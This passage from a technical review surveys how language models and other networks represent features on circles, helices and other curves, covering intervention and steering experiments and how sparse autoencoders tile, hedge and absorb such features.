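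Researchers also predicted the geometry of belief states before finding it in a trained model. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a probability for each hidden state and update it as symbols arrive. Because the probabilities add up to 1, those for three hidden states can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points that occur can form a fractal. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on such a process and found the predicted fractal in its activations. Engels and colleagues call this a clear example of a feature that needs several dimensions, though in a toy setting. They looked for something similar in GPT-2 by colouring their top-ranked clusters by the next word. Two clusters, one for "such" and one for "B", showed some grouping, which they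 regard as possible but limited support.

More recent studies start from a property that varies continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses sentence templates in which mainly one value changes, and plots the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 19. Ages, temperatures and days lay on smooth curves. Colours formed a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface on which hue runs in a circle and lightness provides a second dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports rings for days and months and a curve for age in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. For the rings, Dalili and Mahdavi first centred the activations within each sentence, which removes the kind of shared shift that Gupta and colleagues measured.

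The most elaborate shape so far is a map of the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a linear map from the top eight principal components of the activations to each object's position on a sphere, and tested it on each object in turn, leaving that object out of the fit. The predictions were good in six of the seven models. In the best cases they explained 65–85% of the variance, with a median error of 12° to 21°. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°.

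Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether the models might instead store a flat map, as an earlier study had found for places on Earth. A flat map's longitude coordinate jumps at one edge, and they found no sign of such a coordinate in the top components. The sphere locates objects much less precisely than the models can, since one model, when asked directly, located over 70% of the objects to within 1°. The sphere also depends on the prompt, and it almost disappeared from the top eight components with generic prompts such as "X was named after".

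Similar shapes exist outside language. The curve-detecting neurons that prompted Olah and Batson's experiment belong to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and together they cover the full circle of orientations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* cites later work by Gorton (2024) as evidence for smooth representations of this kind. In speech models, the representation moves around a circle as a word is spoken. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) measures how steadily the angle increases during the word and how close it comes to a full turn by the end, instead of judging the shape from plots.

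### What a plot can establish

Searching thousands of two-dimensional pictures by eye creates a selection problem, because some will look interesting by chance and researchers report only those. The order of the labels gives some protection against this. Seven days placed at random around a centre can appear in 360 circular orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so the chance of finding the calendar order is less than 2% even if a researcher picks the clearest of six planes. Twelve months have about 20 million such orders, so luck is not a plausible explanation for finding them in calendar order.

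Missed shapes are a more serious problem. A person can recognise a circle of months because the calendar is familiar, but may not recognise a shape with no known order. Two-dimensional projections also hide shapes that need more dimensions. A sphere, for example, projects to a filled disc, which is easy to mistake for an unstructured cloud. Engels and colleagues also average their automatic scores over several planes, which dilutes the score of a circle that appears in only one.

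Some structure in a plot comes from how researchers prepare the data. If only the day changes in a set of prompts, the leading components will mostly separate the days. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with more varied prompts and kept the kinds that performed better, which asked about close neighbours in the night sky. Testing on held-out objects guards against an overfitted map, but the selected prompts can still make the sphere seem more prominent than it is in normal use. Averaging has a similar effect. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) computes the mean activation for each value before looking for a shape. This is a reasonable way to study how a model separates values, but it removes the scatter around each mean, and a smooth curve can always be drawn through seven averages.

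Persistent homology, a method from topology, can test for a loop without projecting the data onto a plane. It grows a ball around every point, and a loop is convincing if the hole in the middle stays open over a wide range of ball sizes. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) uses this method to confirm that the circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic are not artefacts of projection. The method is less useful for days and months because they provide only 7 to 12 points, as *Context Is King* (2026) notes. That study instead compares the representations with a template for the expected shape and applies a significance test.

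The result of a significance test also depends on the comparison data. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) examines loops in scGPT, a model trained on gene data. In 11 of 12 layers, the loops were stronger than those in shuffled data, but none of 24 tests was significant compared with a version in which the connections between neighbouring points were rewired.

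Even a real loop can come from ordinary one-dimensional features, as the month circle in the word counts did. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) selected eight elements of a sparse autoencoder trained on text embeddings and recorded how strongly each was active, but not its direction. The colours still formed a manifold, because the elements' activations were correlated. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation, and a plot supports a claim near the bottom of that scale.

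### How common such features are

Engels and colleagues found three clear circles among the about 500 GPT-2 clusters they inspected, and two among about 2,000 Mistral clusters. They gave four possible reasons for finding so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many such features.

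The colour surface and the sky sphere show that some features need more than two dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* also gives evidence that clustering by direction misses features. It compares ways of grouping the elements for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity did not separate the three properties, but statistics on which elements are active together did. However, the test used only three elements per property, and three elements spread around a circle can point in very different directions even if a longer chain of elements would connect them. The clustering by Engels and colleagues did find the days.

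A search based on joint activity recovered structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tried similar techniques on dictionaries for vision models "without great success".

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models, but it gives no count of them, and its evidence comes from properties that the researchers chose because they vary continuously. The closest thing to a count comes from the vision model DINOv3. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose basic units, called blocks, are small subspaces instead of single directions. In DINOv3, the blocks used about three dimensions on average.

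This does not mean that the average feature has three dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the same kind of autoencoder on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features, and sometimes found as many as three straight features in one block. When they supplied blocks of one, two and three dimensions, training did not match each feature to a block of the right size. Under one selection rule, most of the straight features ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and under another, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often.

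*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, applies curved-manifold methods only to concepts with ordered values, such as days and years, because these methods are difficult to extend to unordered categories such as animals. The known examples of curved features therefore mostly involve properties whose order researchers knew in advance, and they are weak evidence of what share of a model's features are curved.

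## Interventions on circular and curved representations

A shape in a model's activations may have no effect on what the model does. For example, GPT-2's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U shape, but Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the shape plays no causal role. Researchers test whether a shape has an effect by changing the representation inside the model, letting the rest of the network run, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the shape.

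### Arithmetic with days and months

Engels and colleagues tested the weekday and month circles with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 weekday prompts, and doing the same with months gives 144. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month above all the others.

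| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 cannot do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. The two larger models also fail when the same sums are written as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

For the larger models, the intervention had four steps:

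1. Record the activations at the name of the starting day across all the prompts, and keep their top five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map, which Engels and colleagues call a circular probe, from these components to a circle on which the days are evenly spaced.
3. In a prompt about Monday, write in the circle position of another day, such as Thursday. Replace everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the prompts.
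4. Compare the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next words, of the original answer and the new one.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the layer's whole activation from a prompt about Thursday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. The plane of the circle therefore contains enough information for the model to identify the day in the prompt.

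The intervention also usually worked better than copying all five principal components, even though the circle lies within them. This is because the five-component version left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest apparently still carried some information about the original day. The design therefore tests whether the circle is sufficient, but not whether it is necessary.

An intervention on a circular representation has to change both coordinates together. If the days of the week lie on a circle with Monday at (1, 0), Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Changing only Monday's first coordinate to Thursday's gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. But the full edit from Monday to Thursday can also be described with one-dimensional features, by giving each day its own direction in the plane, removing the Monday direction and adding the Thursday direction.

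To see how Mistral 7B uses the plane, Engels and colleagues moved the point to 100 angles and to distances of up to twice the circle's radius from the centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This rules out a single line as the representation of the day, but not seven one-dimensional features, because a network that compared the point with seven fixed directions and chose the best match would also divide the plane into seven wedges.

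The circular probe learns from the correct labels, so it could pick up directions that work only in the layer where researchers fit it. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe inside the plane that their sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8. Intervening in that layer with the second probe gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe (more negative means more successful). When they moved both probes to layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the ordinary probe had no effect (0.03). The autoencoder's plane seems closer to something several layers share.

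Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion about the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Its representations of the months also form a circle, but for "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle. The periodic features used in the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12, which suit decimal numbers.

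This is compatible with the patching results. If the model reads the month from the circle and converts it to a number, changing the point on the circle changes the answer even though the addition happens elsewhere. The intervention shows that later layers read the circle, but not which algorithm they then apply.

### Adding numbers on a helix

The ordinary number mechanism has a curved representation of its own, the generalised helix mentioned earlier. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. They modelled the activation for a number a as

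h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C maps these nine quantities into activation space. The linear term stretches the circles into a helix.

A model that represents numbers on a helix can add them by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, for example, 47 is seven tenths of the way round and 38 is eight tenths. The sum is one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. The circle with period 100 gives the rough size of the sum. Interpretability researchers call this the Clock algorithm, and had previously found it in small networks trained only on modular addition.

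To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They compared several replacements, taking the layer where each worked best:

| Replacement | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The whole true activation | 8.34 |
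| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| Top nine principal components of the true activation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the principal components, even though the components were computed from the true activation and the helix from a formula. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This tests whether those dimensions are necessary, which the weekday experiments did not do.

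Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carry the two helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. The inputs to the most important neurons vary with the helices' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They suspect that the neurons use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

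The helix does not capture all of GPT-J's representation of numbers. It did worse than the principal components on tasks that required dividing by five and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, or solving x − a = 0.

These results are hard to explain with a separate, unrelated feature for each number. The fitted formula also placed held-out numbers in sensible positions, which a list of 100 unrelated directions could not do. But each point on the helix is a sum of nine directions, each multiplied by a number. These count as nine one-dimensional features if value-coding features are allowed. The experiments support composition as addition, but the cosines and sines conflict with intensity as scaling, as do the value-coding features in the toy networks.

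### Counting characters in a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku's curved representation of the position in a line of text is useful for predicting line breaks. This task occurs naturally in its training data because source code, email archives and court rulings often have lines of limited width. The model has to track its position in the line, infer the width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit. It receives text as a sequence of token numbers, without the tokens' lengths. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that by the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability.

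They began with a dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a method similar to a sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features responded to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55, with about two active at a time. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line, because the probe only requires the curve to rise steadily along some direction.

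The model builds and uses the curve in several stages:

- **Counting.** In the first layer, each of several attention heads writes its output along a nearly straight ray. Their sum is a curve, and heads in the second layer sharpen it.
- **Comparing.** An attention head decides which earlier word to attend to by comparing two vectors with a dot product. Certain heads carry out the rotation described earlier, so they attend strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full.
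- **Measuring the gap.** One such head cannot tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads with different offsets work together.
- **Deciding.** The number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary therefore separates the words that fit from those that do not.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by setting the character-count subspace to zero in one early layer of the model. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

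In a more precise test, they used a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters of a 50-character limit. The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, needed ten more characters, so the model predicted a line break. They then subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count. Making this change only in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

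They also predicted an error the model should make. In files that record code changes, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks a point from which to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were related to code. The error is good evidence for the counting mechanism because they predicted it from the heads' behaviour on other text.

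These tests do not favour a curve over discrete features, since either description can produce each substituted activation. Gurnee and colleagues likewise regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of one object, with the features acting as local coordinates along it. The curve is the simpler description because it represents the comparison of count and width as a single rotation, while the features require a large table of pairwise interactions. The paper calls the added complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax".

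The two descriptions were also useful at different times. The team made little progress at first with one-dimensional probes and patching, partly because they were looking for quantities the model did not represent cleanly. They used the discrete features to work out where to look. Fitting the curve then required a variable with a known order, such as a character count, and they expect this to be difficult for concepts that are harder to parametrise.

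### Steering along a curve

A fixed steering vector moves a model's activations in a straight line. If a concept's values lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the region that the model's activations normally occupy.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compares interventions along a straight line and along a curve in Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a curve. The researchers then tried to change an activation for a mean of 300 so that the model would predict a mean of 500. Moving the activation in a straight line towards the one for 700 brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions much more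 spread out, whereas moving it along the curve kept their standard deviation close to 100.

The spread may be wide because the model treats the midpoint as partly one belief and partly the other. An equal mixture of distributions centred on 300 and 700 has a standard deviation of about 224.

A family of directions, rather than a single one, describes this curve. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate direction for each mean, and it was 87% to 99% accurate depending on the layer. A direction that distinguished 300 from 350 worked progressively worse for means further away. By moving smoothly from one direction to the next, the researchers could steer the mean from 300 to about 500 without changing the spread.

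They also found that the activations for all combinations of mean and spread are not the sum of a curve for the mean and a curve for the spread. If mean and spread are two features, they do not compose by addition. Treating the pair as a single two-dimensional feature restores additive composition but makes it harder to say what result would contradict the hypothesis.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path on weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activation in 50 steps from one answer to another. They scored each path by adding up how far the model's outputs strayed from those it normally produces, so lower is better.

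| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Moving the activation along the curve changed the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, the answer tended to jump from the first value to the last, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. The method itself accounts for part of this difference, because the curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, where the model should answer "Tuesday."

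Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem by running the test in reverse. They started from a desired sequence of outputs and used optimisation to find activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

The jumps also bear on whether the weekdays are one circular feature. On a flat circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday. If the later layers simply chose the day whose direction matched best, the model would still answer Tuesday and Wednesday along the way, though with less confidence. If the seven days had perpendicular directions, the answer would jump straight from Monday to Thursday. The jumps therefore fit either separate features or a curve that bends through many dimensions, but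 not a flat circle with this simple readout.

In these experiments, the steered concept is itself the model's answer, and it is less clear whether steering along curves helps with broader behaviour. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examined a dataset about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and found that the best steering direction varied across activation space. This suggests that a single vector is a poor fit, but the dataset was also one of the few on which the paper's curved method did worse than ordinary steering.

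### A network that stores position by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks whose representations, unlike those discussed so far, do not fit the idea that different contents have different directions. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary, to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. Networks with between 48 and 1,024 hidden units all reached at least 95% accuracy.

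The smallest networks represented a symbol by a direction and its position by the length of the vector. Suppose that the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "b, d, b" then becomes

h = 1.01 b + 0.1 d

The largest part is b, so the network outputs "b". It receives this output as its next input and subtracts 1 × b, which leaves 0.1 d + 0.01 b. Now d is largest, and after the network removes it, only the last b remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

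They compared three ways of changing an item in the stored sequence. The first assumes that each position has its own linear subspace, and the second assumes that each pair of neighbouring positions has one. The third adds the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of sequences that the network then repeated with the intended change.

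| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two linear descriptions fail completely at 48 and 64 units, and at least one of them works almost perfectly from 256 units upwards. A likely reason is that small networks lack room for the 270 distinguishable directions that thirty symbols in nine positions would need, whereas the onion needs only 30. Small networks also used linear subspaces when they did not receive their own outputs as inputs while repeating the sequence, because without those inputs they could not peel the onion.

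The scaled edit also works in the large networks, which do have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think this is because those networks also close their input gates in order of position, which the scales can imitate. A successful edit is therefore not enough to identify the representation. The argument about the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear edits and on the results from probes. Probes that read the whole sequence at once failed, even when they were nonlinear, while a probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time was 98% accurate.

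Nonlinear edits need this kind of care. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that sufficiently complex nonlinear maps between a network and a proposed algorithm can achieve a nearly perfect match even when the network cannot do the task. The onion edit is much more constrained, with one vector per symbol and a simple formula for the scales. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that make the scale depend on position, its accuracy fell to 21%.

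Of the results here, this one comes closest to ruling out a description by many one-dimensional features. "b in first place" and "b in third place" share a direction, so no set of directions can separate them. One could still define 30 features, one for each symbol, but a value of 1.01 for b would encode two positions rather than a strength. The onion representation satisfies the addition assumption, because the state is a sum of symbol vectors, but violates the assumption that scaling represents a feature's intensity.

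There is no evidence yet that large language models use onion representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no pretrained language model was known to have a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, and it counts the circles of Engels and colleagues as linear but multidimensional. Onion representations also suit only sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models may still have a reason to use something similar, because they have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small state. The rescaling between layers would not prevent this, since multiplying the whole state by one factor preserves the relative sizes of its parts.

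## What sparse autoencoders do with curved, correlated and dense features

Engels and colleagues found the circles of days and months by clustering the elements of a sparse autoencoder, and Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count curve with the help of ten elements from a similar dictionary. Both groups had to reassemble the shape from pieces. Sparse autoencoders share the toy model's assumptions, so they describe any data as a sum of sparse directions, whether or not the network stores its features that way. To judge what we can learn about a network from a dictionary, we need to know what sparse autoencoders do with data that break these assumptions.

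### Spanning a curve or tiling it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, starts from the same additive picture as Modell and colleagues, in which a layer's state is a sum of points, one from the manifold of each active feature. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of small dimension k. Bhalla and colleagues prove results in this setting but do not claim that networks satisfy it.

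An autoencoder can represent a manifold in two ways:

- **Capture:** a fixed group of at most k elements rebuilds every point on the manifold. The elements span its subspace, and their strengths change smoothly as the point moves. (Strengths cannot be negative, so a circle around the origin takes at least three elements, although it lies in a plane.)
- **Tiling:** many elements each respond to one region of the manifold. Place cells in the brain's hippocampus work similarly, since each is active in one part of an animal's surroundings.

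A small example shows why training can favour tiling. Suppose a feature's values lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder's elements point in evenly spaced directions. With four elements, the autoencoder can rebuild every point exactly from the two elements on either side of it. A point halfway between two elements needs a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a point exactly on an element needs only 1. With more elements, every point is close to one of them, so the total strength and the L1 penalty fall. If the autoencoder may use only one element per point, extra elements reduce the reconstruction error instead.

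| Elements | Average total strength (two active, exact reconstruction) | Average squared error (one active) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Bhalla and colleagues prove that accurate reconstruction leads to capture if the dictionary contains k elements that span the manifold's subspace and no two elements are too similar. For a circle, every pair of elements must have a cosine similarity below 1/3. Twenty-four elements evenly spaced around a circle violate this condition, since neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes an idealised decoder in place of the trained encoder.

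To see which solution training finds, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest elements on each input. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active elements. With fewer, they split the manifolds among unrelated groups of elements. With more, many redundant elements were active at each point and no small group accounted for the whole shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. The result therefore depends on the number of active elements, which researchers choose before they know what the features look like.

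On layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five types of autoencoder and measured how many elements each needed to reconstruct each known manifold. As elements were added, the explained variance (the share of the variation that the reconstruction reproduces) kept rising well past the manifold's dimension before it levelled off. This is dilution, in which an autoencoder spreads a manifold over more elements than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some elements that were active every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. Examining one of these elements would not reveal that the model places years on a continuous curve.

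Different autoencoders learned different individual directions but recovered very similar geometry for particular manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some common complaints about the method, such as dictionaries that change between training runs and unreliable steering with single elements. Many different sets of dictionary elements can cover a curve equally well, and steering along one element moves the activation off the curve. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test how much of the instability it accounts for.

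### Finding the tiles that belong together

When Bhalla and colleagues searched for manifolds by joint activity instead of direction, they used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if element i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

exp( Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ )

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each element is active on its own, and the couplings Jᵢⱼ describe the direct dependence between two elements after accounting for all the others. Elements that capture a manifold together have positive couplings because they are active together. Elements that tile it have negative couplings, since an input about Monday activates the Monday tile and not the Thursday tile. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The search therefore groups elements with strong couplings of either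 sign.

The couplings can be read as direct dependence only if every pattern of activity is possible. Shi and colleagues note that a TopK autoencoder breaks this condition because it always has the same number of active elements. The search on Llama used the BatchTopK variant, which fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, so the objection applies less directly. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping as a workaround until researchers have methods whose basic units are manifolds.

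### Common curves and rare features

Tiling uses up a dictionary's limited supply of elements. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether it could also stop larger dictionaries from finding rare features. They treat training as a problem of allocating N elements among features. Feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ elements, which leaves a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. The best dictionary minimises Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ). They assume that each element represents one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces.

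An on/off feature needs one element, and a second brings no benefit. If all features are like this, a dictionary with N elements learns the N most common ones. On a circle, more elements can keep lowering the loss. With an L1 penalty of weight 0.1, an on/off feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the loss when the dictionary lacks it and 0.1 when the dictionary has it, so one element lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. For the circle above, going from four to eight elements lowers the loss by 0.1 × (1.27 − 1.05) = 0.022, or about 0.0055 per added element. Adding these elements therefore lowers the total loss more than learning a missing on/off feature if the circle occurs more than about 165 times as often as that feature. For going from 8 to 24 elements, the circle must occur about 2,900 times as often.

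Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary elements representing it. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the others were on/off. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million elements found 3 million features.

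Whether real dictionaries behave this way depends on the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the spheres could absorb at least 10,000 dictionary elements. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two elements per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, which is close to capture. Varying distance is the more realistic case, since a feature's intensity varies in language models and the weekday circle is the cross-section of a cone.

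A likely reason is that these ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activate an element when a weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold. On a circle of fixed radius, the threshold can select a narrow arc. If the radius varies, a strong input far from the arc also passes the threshold. TopK autoencoders activate the elements with the largest values, so they can select a range of angles at any radius. This may explain part of the tiling in Llama 3.1 8B, although Bhalla and colleagues report dilution averaged over all their autoencoder types.

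Evidence from real dictionaries is mixed on whether many elements tile the same curve. If they did, their nearest neighbours would have cosine similarities close to 1. Few elements had such close neighbours in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. A meaningful share did in an autoencoder for the image network InceptionV1, but these may be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues also estimated α from how often the Gemma Scope elements are active. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 in one dictionary and −0.74 in another, which they interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. Under their formula, though, these slopes would make α negative, which is outside the range the model covers. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether large dictionaries waste elements on common curves.

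### Merging correlated features

Correlated features cause errors even when every feature is a single direction. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-element autoencoder on data with two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂. The element should learn f₁, the more common feature, and ignore f₂.

| How f₂ occurs | What the element learned |
|---|---|
| Independently of f₁ | f₁ alone |
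| Only with f₁, on 20% of its inputs | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| On 20% of inputs with f₁ and 10% of the others | A mixture under a weak sparsity penalty, f₁ alone under a strong one |
| On 10% of inputs with f₁ and 20% of the others | f₁ minus some f₂ |

The second row follows from the squared error. An element that points along f₁ misses f₂, which is present on a fifth of the inputs that activate the element, so the average error is 0.2. If the autoencoder uses the same direction for reading and writing, the error is lowest along f₁ + 0.24f₂, where it averages 0.15. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging". A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent it here, because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so the mixture does not activate the element more often.

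To measure hedging in language models, they trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 new elements to each and continued training. If the old elements had absorbed parts of features the dictionary lacked, they should shift along the directions of the new elements as these learn the missing features. The old elements did shift more along those directions than along random ones. The effect was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 elements or fewer, but was still present at 65,536.

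A merged element can be accurate, because the network may place correlated features in overlapping directions, as it does when interference is constructive. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary that reproduces this arrangement describes the model correctly. The activations alone do not show whether the network or the autoencoder merged the features.

### Absorbing and splitting them

Larger dictionaries reduce hedging but make another error, absorption, more common. *A is for Absorption* (2024) analyses a general feature and a specific one that occurs only with it, such as "starts with S" and the word "short". Suppose their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and both features have strength 1. An ideal dictionary uses one element for each feature, so an input with both has a total strength of 2.

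Now change the first element so that it subtracts δ times the specific feature when it reads the input, and add δw₁ to the direction that the second element writes. On inputs with both features, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

As δ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect, but the total activation strength falls from 2 to 1. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" element doesn't activate on "short", and the "short" element represents both "short" and "starts with S". If the penalty also accounts for the length of the decoder directions, it still falls, from 2 to 1.41.

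Shi and colleagues describe such a case in Gemma 2 2B. An element for words starting with S generally worked well but did not activate on "short", where another element carried the first-letter information. Across dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with width, but these figures come from a single spelling task and depend on hand-set thresholds.

Larger dictionaries also split features. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and others on data drawn from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, which have two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed elements had a lower combined loss than the best two-element dictionary. Elements that split a concept more finely may therefore reflect the training objective rather than finer distinctions in the model.

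### Co-occurrence or correlation

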